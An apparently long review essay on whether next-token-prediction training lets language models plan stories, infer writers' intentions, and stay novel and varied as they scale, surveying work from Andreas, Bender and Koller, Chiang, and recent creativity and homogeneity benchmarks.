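In Haiku's couplet, the planned rhyme comes seven words after the end of the first line. In a 5,000-token crime story, the gap between the letter on page one and the explanation on the last page is several hundred times longer. The story also requires a different kind of planning. A rhyming poet gets the sound from the previous line and only has to find a word that fits it, while the crime writer has to invent the ending, choose an opening that hides it, and keep the clues, the policeman and the widow's cheerfulness consistent with it.

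There is little evidence of planning at anything like that length. Hanna and Ameisen discuss Dong and colleagues (2025), who predicted features of a story from a model's activity while it processed the request. They also mention a study that predicted the topic of a paragraph before the model began writing it. Neither result meets their definition of planning, because predicting what a model will write doesn't show that the model is working towards it. For example, anyone who reads a request for a crime story can predict that it will include a body and a detective, without planning the story.

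The longest stretch of text that a hidden goal has plausibly shaped is a written-out chain of reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who nudged models towards a wrong answer and found that they often wrote explanations leading to it. The models must have had the answer in view while they wrote the steps. But the nudge came from the researchers, so this shows a model writing towards an ending that somebody else suggested. (A model can also write an outline before the story, which puts the ending ahead of the opening much as the reversed path does in the maze.)

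Hanna and Ameisen's explanation of why planning appears late is encouraging for the scaling argument. They think planning is hard for a network to learn, so models learn it only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss. Models would then learn to plan for phrases like "an accountant" first, because these are common and the planned word is nearby. Couplets would come later and plots might come later still, perhaps much later, because inferring a plot barely lowers the average loss. They also note that ordinary training reduces the pressure to plan, because it supplies the right word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own bad openings, which may push it harder towards planning.

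If a current model planned whole stories, it would therefore be hard to tell whether it learned to do so from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Researchers could settle this by repeating the steering test on base models, which have only been pretrained, ranging from small to very large. They would change the model's internal representation of the culprit before a mystery names one, then check whether the clues change. But the largest open model in either study had 32 billion parameters, and planning a whole story may require a far larger one.

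## Whether predicting a writer's words requires modelling the writer's intentions

People's reasons for writing affect the words they choose. A crime writer who wants readers to grow fond of a murderer might give the murderer good jokes and an old dog. To predict the writer's words well, a model might have to work out what the writer was trying to do. The strongest reply to the design-constraint argument is therefore that next-token training teaches a model about writers' intentions, even though it rewards only prediction.

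### The name on the last page

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this reply the day after GPT-4's release. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit. To predict the next word, Sutskever said, a model has to understand the book. His argument runs roughly like this:

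1. Text is "a projection of the world", including people's hopes and motivations.
2. To predict text very accurately, a network has to learn a representation of the process that produced it.
3. The more accurate the prediction, the more detailed the representation.
4. So a network that predicts text well enough will represent people's hopes and motivations.

The detective novel supports his case better than he showed. Suppose that by page 200 the nephew has a motive, no alibi and mud on his boots. A detective would arrest him, but an experienced reader would suspect somebody else, because an author who wanted the nephew to be guilty would have hidden such obvious evidence. The best guess at the culprit's name therefore depends on how the author is trying to mislead the reader, as well as on what the characters did.

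The "has to" in premise 2 is the weak point, because a model can predict text very well on average and still get the name on the last page wrong. Even a perfect predictor needs to represent only those differences in intention that show up in the words. One author may write the widow's story to make readers love a murderer, and another to win a bet that she can. If both would write the same sentences, a model can't learn to distinguish them from the text. More text can rule out some motives, but several may still fit equally well, no matter how much text there is.

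### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes a narrower claim that experimenters can test:

1. The person who wrote a document had particular beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. A large collection of documents contradicts itself, but a single document mostly doesn't.
3. So a model that predicts the rest of a document well has to infer what sort of author wrote the beginning.
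4. Networks often learn hidden features of text, such as grammar, that nobody labelled for them.
5. So language models will sometimes represent an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and these representations will affect what the models write.

Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling them by author. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98 per cent of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. When he started the network in the average state produced by A authors' articles, it wrote what an A author would write 89 per cent of the time.

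Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The unit predicted good and bad ratings with 92 per cent accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating. When the researchers fixed the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote praise or complaints, respectively. Li and colleagues (2021) edited a model's representation of a beaker in a set of laboratory instructions, changing it from full to empty. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out.

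These experiments show more than correlation, because changing the representation changed the text. But the intentions involved are simple. A reviewer who wants to praise a pair of trousers shows it in nearly every sentence, so a model gets plenty of evidence. The crime writer hides her purpose, and her first chapter seems only affectionate. The beaker is a fact about the laboratory, and an author would need to keep track of it whatever her purpose was. Andreas calls the results narrow slices of belief, desire and intention, and he gives an example of a model failing to keep even a simple story consistent. Given a sentence about never having eaten grilled cheese "before my mother died", a version of GPT-3 continued that she always made it for the narrator as a child.

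Another difference is that a person usually has some intention before she writes a sentence. According to Andreas, a language model starts without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs and accumulates information about the supposed author as it samples each token. If it happens to sample "ate", any intention that would explain the word forms only after the word is chosen. A prompt can reduce this difference by describing the author or her aim in advance.

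### What the octopus is missing

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what people mean by it. Their argument depends on a definition:

1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. These intents concern something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives the expressions but not the intents.
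3. One side of a relation doesn't contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. So the model can't learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

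Bender and Koller call the islanders' messages a projection of their communicative intents, and Sutskever also calls text a projection. Both sides agree that intentions leave traces in language, but they disagree about how much of those intentions anyone can reconstruct from the traces. Bender and Koller think reconstructing them is hopeless without some other source of evidence.

Bender and Koller's octopus story shows only that the octopus can't connect words to objects and doesn't share A's situation. It sees no bear, and nothing happens to it if its advice is bad. But it might still infer that A is frightened and wants help, because her messages resemble earlier ones and it has seen how B answered those. Its reply to A's catapult, "Cool idea, great job!", is a fairly good answer to someone who is proud of what she built. Bender and Koller would reply that A supplies all the meaning in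 that exchange. That may be true of the octopus's reply, but the octopus could still have learned something about what A wanted.

The octopus also has a purpose of its own, since it cuts the cable out of loneliness. The thought experiment therefore can't show that a lack of purpose causes the failure.

Connecting words to real objects matters less in fiction than in an emergency. Bender and Koller allow that communicative intents can concern a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind. If a widow in a story eats a letter, nobody can point to that letter, including the writer. A writer who had never handled paper might describe the taste badly, but she could still understand why the widow had to get rid of the letter.

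Much of the later debate is about how to define meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others. It also criticises researchers who cite the argument as if it described a fault in current models that a better training technique could fix. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that the argument's definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with text. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches an answer more favourable to language models by using the philosopher Gottlob Frege's notion of a word's sense, as distinct from the object the word refers to.

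Some evidence also suggests that text carries more information about the world than the octopus story implies. Sutskever gave the example of networks trained only on text that could place red closer to orange than to blue. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto those of a vision model accurately enough to retrieve the matching visual concepts. Both examples concern what words have in common across many writers, so they don't show that a model can recover what one writer was trying to do in one story.

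Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, replace the all-or-nothing question with a measurable one. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the words, and C the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after someone has read the words is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The term H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that would remain even with the context, and I(M; C | U) is what the context would clear up. If there are K possible meanings, a system that has only the words can guess the right one with a probability p of at most

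p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log₂(K − 1)

where h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose that an editor's note, "Make it darker", has nine possible meanings, such as a sadder ending, more blood or a nastier widow. Suppose also that the words leave two bits of uncertainty, as much as a choice between four equally likely options. Then no reader of the note alone can be right more than about 65 per cent of the time. If knowing the context removes one and a half of those bits, the ceiling rises to about 94 per cent.

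The ceiling applies even to a perfect learner with infinite training text, so scaling can't raise it. But 65 per cent is far better than one in nine, so the theorem still allows a model to infer a lot about intentions, though it doesn't guarantee that training on text alone would reach the ceiling. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context. An editor who pastes her previous letters into the request turns some of that context into words the model can read. Giving the model more of this context may therefore help it infer a user's intention even when more training text can't.

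Current systems are also not quite in the octopus's position. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interprets Bender and Koller as allowing that images, especially combined with cooperative interaction, might change the outcome. Many models now train on images, and preference training adds evidence about whether an answer gave people what they wanted.

### Why perfect prediction is not omniscience

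Sutskever has also claimed that next-token prediction could produce models that surpass the people they learn from. In a 2023 interview, Patel asked him whether a model that learns to imitate people could only match them. Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He said this person need not exist, because a good enough model of ordinary people could extrapolate to an extraordinary person, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

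A base model's training objective favours likely continuations over better ones. Suppose someone gives the model the words "The finest crime story ever written begins as follows". In existing text, such a sentence mostly introduces a joke, an advertisement or somebody's favourite opening. A perfect predictor would produce these in the proportions found in that text. Even if the model had learned enough to write a finer story than any in its training text, that story would be a poor prediction of what comes next. Further pretraining would make the model's output match existing writing more closely, and might even remove some departures that happened to be better.

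A more detailed prompt can direct the model towards better writers, as long as the training text contains writers of the kind described. For a story unlike anything in the training text, the prompt may have to be so specific that the person writing it does much of the inventing. The model could still combine what it learned from thousands of authors rather than copy the single best one, but its training objective doesn't favour the best combination.

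An experiment that Andreas describes supports both his view and this objection to Sutskever's. Lin and colleagues (2022) tested models on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38 to 58 per cent. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 per cent. The models evidently contained some knowledge that they didn't use until the prompt suggested an author who would use it. A model could likewise have learned how good mysteries work and still write a mediocre one, because mediocre ones are common.

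In December 2024, Sutskever told a machine-learning conference that "Pre-training as we know it will end" (New Savanna, 2024). He was forecasting where progress would come from, and could still believe that prediction teaches models about people's motives.

### Ten thousand choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang is less concerned with what models can infer than with who makes the decisions in a work of art. Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, argues as follows:

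1. Art results from a great many choices, large and small. A story of ten thousand words takes something like ten thousand.
2. A user who writes a prompt of a hundred words makes about a hundred.
3. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative.
4. So the result isn't interesting art.

Premise 3 overlooks the possibility that sampling picks either "read" or "ate" instead of averaging them, and that the model can then build on that word. If Andreas is right, the model can also continue as an author with a particular aim would, even if that author resembles no single writer in the training text. The results may still be poor. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, rejects the idea that the technology itself prevents art, but is puzzled that models that do well at other things write such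 poor poetry.

A long, revised prompt can supply many of the missing choices, and Chiang largely accepts this. His example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his instructions, and exhibited twenty. Chiang says that someone who used tens of thousands of words to control an image could deserve to be called an artist, and that a novelist who wrote 100,000 words of prompts for a novel of the same length could perhaps deserve to be called its author. He doubts that companies want to sell a tool that takes so much work to use. A year later, in the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said he couldn't picture a technology that gives writers more control over sentences than they already have.

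Counting the choices is difficult. Keeping one image in 5,000 conveys about as much information as twelve yes-or-no decisions, which seems very little for months of work, though Miller's revisions added more. But an instruction such as "let the widow tell the story, and have her lie" is a single choice that affects every sentence. Chiang calls his own count an oversimplification, and makes the better point that artistry lies in how large and small choices fit together. A user who reads each sentence of a draft and deliberately keeps or changes it is making both kinds of choice, while one who writes a very long prompt and skims the result has left most of the small choices to the program.

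This argument would apply equally to a program that wasn't trained on next-token prediction. Models improved by scaling may follow long, fussy instructions more faithfully, but they also produce acceptable stories from short ones, which tempts people to make fewer choices. Franceschelli and Musolesi raise the possibility that a model's own reasoning steps could produce the specific, original prompt that good results seem to need, in which case the model would be making the choices that the user had not.

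Chiang also replies that language requires an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT "feels nothing and desires nothing". On his view, a dog can communicate that it is happy to see someone, but ChatGPT can only produce the sentence. The number of choices a writer makes is irrelevant to this argument, since even a two-word apology can be sincere, which a machine-written novel can't be. If he is right, a model would not be communicating anything even if it chose every word brilliantly.

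### Representing, using and having an intention

Chiang compares ChatGPT to the auto-complete on a phone. The blogger Scott Alexander objects to this kind of description in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He argues that evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. He adds that, according to a leading theory in neuroscience, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. He also describes an Anthropic experiment on how Claude predicts the end of a line of text. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position with spiral-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to make comparisons, a method that could not have been guessed from the training objective.

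Knowing that a system was trained to predict tokens doesn't tell us what happens inside it. Its training therefore doesn't rule out intentions, but showing that it has them requires separate evidence.

One claim is that a model represents an author's intention. Researchers can test this by looking for a feature inside the network that tracks the author's aim in texts the model hasn't seen, as the unit in the review network did. They also need to rule out simpler explanations, such as a feature that only counts cheerful words. Scaling could plausibly help, as it may with planning, because subtle aims affect few words and models probably learn them late. Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling still applies to any part of the intention that the words don't determine.

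Another claim is that the model uses the representation when it writes. To test this, as with planning, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the text changes to match, because detecting it doesn't show that the model uses it. They have done this for a reviewer's mood and for a planned rhyme. For the crime story, they would switch the author's aim from making readers love the widow to making them fear her, and check whether the jokes and the dog change too. Scaling could also improve the model's ability to use the representation, but better pretraining alone won't make it choose a good author's aim over a common one.

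The remaining claim is that the model has a purpose of its own. Neither kind of experiment tests this directly, because a model could represent and use a writer's intentions without sharing them, as an actor can represent Macbeth's ambition and use it in every line without wanting to be king. Andreas, who defends the other two claims, says that his encyclopedia network as a whole "clearly" has no communicative intent, since it holds no consistent beliefs from one article to the next. He hopes that such models will be a starting point for systems that have such intent.

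Alexander's comparison with evolution is weakest here, because pretraining doesn't reward a model for wanting anything. Evolution favoured animals that wanted food because hunger helped them to eat. But a lasting aim that affected a model's output would make its predictions worse. For example, a model that always tried to make readers love the murderer would mispredict authors who wanted readers to hate him. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a system may get better results by pursuing an aim across many steps. If scaling ever produces a model with its own purpose, it is more likely to do so through added compute for reinforcement learning than through predicting more novels.

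## What happens to novelty and diversity as models grow

If the scaling argument is right, larger models should produce work that is more novel and varied, as well as more correct. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to models from one family that differ mainly in size. Novelty is how far an output departs from existing work or from the usual answer, and diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from each other. A model that had a widow eat a letter in every story might score well for novelty but would score badly for diversity.

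### Molecules and programs

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, ran the test in chemistry, where software can estimate whether an answer is good. They asked models to write molecules, each as a line of text, with a particular property, such as being easy to make in a laboratory. Each model attempted every request 100 times in each of five runs. An attempt counted as "fully creative" if the molecule had the property, was missing from a large reference collection, and didn't repeat another molecule in the batch.

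The average share of fully creative attempts fell from 0.394 for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to 0.126 for the one with 70 billion. For the same sizes of Llama 3, it fell from 0.556 to 0.205. These averages cover the first four requests in the table, which gives the Llama 3 results as percentages of all attempts.

| Requested property | Successful, 8 billion | Successful, 70 billion | Fully creative, 8 billion | Fully creative, 70 billion |
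|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes from the blood into the brain | 77 | 98 | 67 | 35 |
| Absorbed by the intestine | 78 | 98 | 59 | 22 |
| Resembles known drugs | 49 | 95 | 45 | 13 |
| Easy to make | 85 | 99 | 52 | 12 |
| Prefers oil to water by a stated amount | 22 | 58 | 21 | 49 |

The larger model was more reliable on all five requests, but on the first four it kept producing the same molecules. When asked for something easy to make, it succeeded 99 times in 100 but produced only about a dozen different molecules. The larger model therefore suits a chemist who wants one good molecule, while the smaller one is better for making a long shortlist. Similarly, an editor who wants twenty openings for a crime story would gain little from a model that repeated one good opening.

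On the last request, the larger model's molecules were about as varied as the smaller model's, so a larger model isn't necessarily more repetitive. Because it was also more accurate, it produced more than twice as many fully creative results. For the smaller Llama 3 model, raising the sampling temperature from 0.25 to 1 increased variety without lowering the success rate. Tao and colleagues didn't vary the temperature for the larger model, which might regain some variety at a setting above the 1 they used.

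Programming shows a milder version of the same pattern. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has 1,859 problems based on two of Boden's three kinds of creativity. For combination, a model has to write one program that merges methods from different areas. For exploration, it has to solve a problem without the usual method. In one exploration problem, the model has to work out how many hamburgers someone can make with certain ingredients and a fixed budget, without using the method most programmers would choose, which is to repeatedly halve the range of possible answers.

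The researchers compared each exploration program with an ordinary solution to the same problem, and each combination program with the programs that had supplied its parts. They used two formulas:

novelty = (1 − similarity in meaning) + (1 − share of four-character sequences in common)

creativity = average of (quality × novelty)

Researchers tested six post-trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models solved more problems, but their novelty fell or levelled off. The researchers call this "convergence-by-scaling" and suggest that larger models fit common patterns more closely. The creativity score still rose because quality is 1 if a program works and 0 if it doesn't, and more of the larger models' programs worked.

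However, average novelty includes the programs that failed, and a program can differ from the ordinary solution simply because it is wrong. Dividing the creativity score by the success rate gives the novelty of the working programs alone. The paper's results for two models from different families show how much this matters:

| Problems and model | Solved | Average novelty, all programs | Average novelty, working programs |
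|---|---|---|---|
| Combination, Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| Combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36% | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| Exploration, Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Exploration, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24% | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Leaving out the failures reverses the order of the two models on combination and doubles the gap on exploration. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because the weaker model probably solved only the easiest problems. But it shows that a decline in average novelty across all programs doesn't establish that the good ones became less novel.

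Wang and colleagues also ran every model at a temperature of 0.1, so each program was close to the model's single most likely answer. Their results therefore concern novelty and are weak evidence of how varied the programs would be if a user asked for several.

### Counting different ideas

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured diversity in a way that ignores rewording. In one of their tasks, models had to solve practical problems with everyday objects. At each step a model suggested ten ways to continue, and software grouped the suggestions that meant the same thing. From each group's share of the probability, p, the researchers calculated

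semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten suggestions mean the same thing, to 2.30 (with natural logarithms), when all ten differ and are equally likely. When people judged which of two models produced the broader range of ideas, their choices agreed moderately well with this measure, and better than with simpler counts of different words.

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at fulfilling a task without exploring a wider range of ideas. Llama 3.1's entropy score was 2.13 at 8 billion parameters and 2.08 at 405 billion, while its score for meeting the task's requirements rose from 0.27 to 0.51. Vicuna, an older family, had entropies of 2.19, 1.96 and 2.17 at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

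But these scores were already close to the maximum. An entropy of 2.13 corresponds to 8.4 equally likely ideas out of ten, and 2.08 to 8.0. Ten suggestions are too few to show whether the largest model has a far wider range of ideas. The measure could have detected a collapse like the one in the molecule study, but none appeared in these families.

Tan and colleagues also had four models write stories that linked a given first sentence to a given last one. The small Llama model's continuations scored 1.89 for entropy, compared with 2.17 for GPT-4o's and 2.19 for Qwen3 32B's in both of its modes. GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B also wrote much more coherent stories than the Llama model. These models differ in more than size, but the comparison shows no sign that better storytelling reduces variety.

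### What word tests measure

The Divergent Association Task, a well-known test of creativity, asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Software then calculates the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid nouns. People who score well also tend to do well on other tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 and even the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 outscored people on the task.

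To check whether the test works for models, Nakajima and colleagues used it to score nouns drawn at random from a lexical database. No family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature. Most families also scored higher when the researchers named the test and told them to maximise their score. Because a procedure with no creative ability can get a high score, a high score is poor evidence that a model is creative, and a small decline from one model size to the next is poor evidence that creativity has been lost.

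The researchers' replacement test still requires ten words that differ from each other, but each must also be associated with a cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Across 539 cues, every model's words were closer to the cue than random words were, so all the models met a minimum standard of relevance. The researchers then ranked the models by how much their words differed from each other. Smaller, faster families generally ranked higher, while larger families produced words closer to the cue and to each other.

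Geometry accounts for part of this trade-off. The software represents each word as a direction in a space with many dimensions and measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their directions. Suppose seven words each have a similarity of 0.3 to the cue and nothing else in common. Their similarity to each other is then 0.3², or 0.09, which gives a novelty score of 91. If their similarity to the cue rises to 0.5, their similarity to each other rises to 0.25 and the novelty score falls to 75. A model that follows the cue more closely will therefore usually get a lower novelty score, even if it is just as inventive.

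Nakajima and colleagues also measured how far each model lay from a line between random words and very common associations, which partly allows for this trade-off. The results were mixed, with a slight edge for the larger families. The study is good evidence that those families stay closer to what the user asked for, and weaker evidence that they are less creative. (The larger families had also been through more training for instructions and reasoning, so size was not the only difference.)

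### One family on three benchmarks

Two other benchmarks that include the Qwen2.5 models don't reproduce the decline in novelty that *CreativeBench* found. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual questions, programs, stories and practical ideas, and scored usefulness, originality and surprise, each from 0 to 100. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined eight tasks from divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning, and scored quality, novelty and diversity from 0 to 1.

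| Qwen2.5 parameters | Overall score, He and colleagues | Story originality, same study | Story usefulness, same study | Novelty, Hou and colleagues | Diversity, same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.9 | 53.4 | 52.7 | 0.398 | 0.445 |
| 14 billion | 35.0 | 61.9 | 55.1 | – | – |
| 32 billion | 35.4 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 0.336 | 0.605 |
| 72 billion | 35.3 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 0.490 | 0.632 |

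He et al. conclude that larger models are not always more creative, because the overall score hardly changes above 14 billion parameters. Much of that plateau comes from how they define surprise. On factual questions and programs, a model's surprise score is its lack of confidence in its own correct answers, so a model that becomes surer of what it knows loses points. On factual questions, the surprise score fell from 19.5 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 6.7 for the largest. The average of only usefulness and originality over the four kinds of task rises steadily as models grow, from 34.1 to 39.6, 41.7 and 42.9.

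The newer Qwen3 family improved even on the full score, from 40.2 at 8 billion parameters to 58.3 at 235 billion, with gains on all four kinds of task. Both models reason before answering. The originality score for their stories rose from 71.0 for the smaller model to 90.7 for the larger.

In the story results for Qwen2.5, larger models wrote more original stories, contrary to the idea that scaling makes outputs converge. Their stories were also less useful, meaning less coherent and less appropriate to the request. A language model scored the stories, so the finding depends on that model's judgments. Similar caution applies to Hou and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5 72B to judge the originality of stories in one of their writing tasks. Some of that model's advantage over smaller Qwen2.5 models could come from it rating writing like its own more highly.

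Hou and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between benchmarks to different meanings of "novelty". A story may be novel compared with text on the web, a program compared with known solutions, and a use for a bottle compared with its usual uses. Across their 17 models, scores for surprise in short stories correlated at −0.25 with scores for finding unusual programs. That is too weak to show a trade-off with so few models, but a single underlying ability would produce a positive correlation. As models grow, their programs may therefore become less novel even if their stories do not.

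### Newer models and older ones

Comparing model generations is a weaker test of scaling, because developers change the data, design and post-training along with the size. The results also conflict. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?*, gave 14 models two short divergent-thinking tests and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. Hou and colleagues found that quality, novelty and diversity were all higher in newer models.

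The largest models also led in Hou and colleagues' results. DeepSeek-V3 came first overall, with 0.749 for quality, 0.616 for novelty and 0.728 for diversity. The best model that researchers could run on their own equipment, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 0.526, 0.490 and 0.632. For two companies, the results include both a main model and a cheaper, presumably smaller, version. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.557 for novelty and 0.733 for diversity, against 0.456 and 0.627 for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4.1 was only slightly ahead of its mini version, at 0.582 and 0.732 against 0.571 and 0.718. If models generally became less novel as they grew, the cheaper versions should have scored higher for novelty.

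The two studies conflict less when the tasks are considered separately. On divergent-thinking tasks like those Haase and colleagues used, Hou and colleagues found no significant advantage for the largest models. The best of these scored 0.768, and the best smaller model scored 0.736. In creative writing, the best of the largest models scored 0.571, and the best smaller model scored 0.424. Short tests may therefore have stopped showing progress while longer writing continued to improve. One of those short tests is the word task on which random nouns can score highest, so a plateau there is even less informative.

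Tan and colleagues found that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, semantic entropy, a measure of variety, rose only from 2.02 to 2.08 on the practical problems, while the score for meeting the requirements rose from 0.42 to 0.63. Newer models therefore improved mainly at producing ideas that work, although semantic entropy had little room to rise.

Some of the improvement that Hou and colleagues found may also arise because newer models learned from newer text. Several of their measures reward text that doesn't overlap with earlier writing. If a model mentions a recent event or repeats a recently popular phrase, software may count that as novel because the reference collection is older. Hou and colleagues list this as a limitation.

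### Models and people

Comparisons with people depend heavily on whether researchers look at average answers or the best ones. Haase and colleagues found that only 0.28 per cent of the models' answers reached the top tenth of human answers, compared with the 10 per cent expected if the models' answers were spread like people's. At that rate, someone who collected 200 independent answers would still have about a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one in the top tenth. The models did produce very good answers, though rarely, which matters for Cropley's ceiling.

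The October 2026 version of KOMBINE covers 35 models and 75 people. Most of the people scored below nearly every model, but the models also reused one another's inventions. These results are compatible because an answer can be better than what a typical person would write and still be one that many other models give. An editor reading a single submission would notice only its quality, but after reading a hundred from different models would also notice the repetition, and might prefer a hundred less polished stories from a hundred people.

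Nakajima and colleagues also asked 11 people to complete their cued word test. The smaller model families came closer to people in novelty, while many of the larger ones stuck to the cue more strictly than people did. With so few participants, the researchers treat this only as a rough guide. If the result holds up, an author might dislike the larger models' strictness in an assistant, since a good association is often only loosely related to the subject.

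None of these scores shows whether a model has a governing plan or a purpose of its own. Listing nouns doesn't require planning toward an ending, and a model can suggest forty uses for a bottle without wanting to use one. The story task that Tan and colleagues set comes closest to testing for a plan, because the model has to reach a given last sentence. The small Llama model scored 0.03 for completing the plot, GPT-4o scored 0.23, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.52 when it reasoned first. More capable models were much better at reaching the ending, but the researchers chose that ending, so the task doesn't test whether a model has a purpose of its own.

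### Size or post-training

Nearly all the models in these studies had been through post-training, so it is hard to isolate the effect of size. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of a model may respond differently to the same post-training. A larger network could learn more thoroughly which answers its trainers prefer and give those answers every time. That would explain the repeated molecules without any fault in next-token prediction. It would also fit the word test, in which the larger families followed instructions more closely.

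The researchers explain their results differently, and none of the three studies isolates the cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of novelty to scaling itself, which they say makes models fit common patterns more closely. Nakajima and colleagues suspect a mixture of scaling, instruction training and safety training, and they call for experiments that change one of these at a time. Tan and colleagues suggest that current training emphasises correct solutions and may limit variety.

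Base models would provide a cleaner test, but there is little evidence on them. The closest evidence comes from Jacobs and Grobol, who found that larger Pythia models relied less on stock phrases. This suggests that more pretraining can make predictions less formulaic, but their sentence-completion test didn't measure how inventive the answers were.

Researchers could repeat the molecule study on base models of several sizes and on their post-trained versions, at a range of temperatures. If larger base models also repeated themselves more, and the frequencies in their training text did not explain it, the sceptics would have direct evidence that scaling next-token prediction reduces variety. If only the post-trained versions repeated themselves more with size, developers could scale the model without losing variety, provided they changed the post-training. A version of the study with stories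 would need human readers as well as software, because a strange opening may be a mistake or an original idea, like the widow eating her letter.

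## Whether the sameness of model writing comes from the objective or from later training

Models from different companies tend to give similar answers to the same creative request. Sceptics often blame next-token prediction, but the models people use have also been post-trained, which could narrow their answers by itself. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions is the best way to separate the two causes.

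### How alike the answers are

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three short tests of verbal creativity. (PNAS Nexus published the study in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.) Participants thought of uses for everyday objects, wrote chains of words in which each word suggested the next, and listed ten unrelated nouns. The main comparison used only seven models, each from a different developer. The researchers used software to represent the meaning of each set of answers as a list of numbers, then measured the distance between every pair of participants. A distance of 0 means two sets have the same meaning.

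| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. When the researchers counted only one-word uses, the gap in variety narrowed to 0.708 for models against 0.850 for people, so shared phrasing may explain part of the gap. Five Llama models were hardly more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that a writer gains little variety by switching to another company's model.

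In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They report 25 models in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to a single request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

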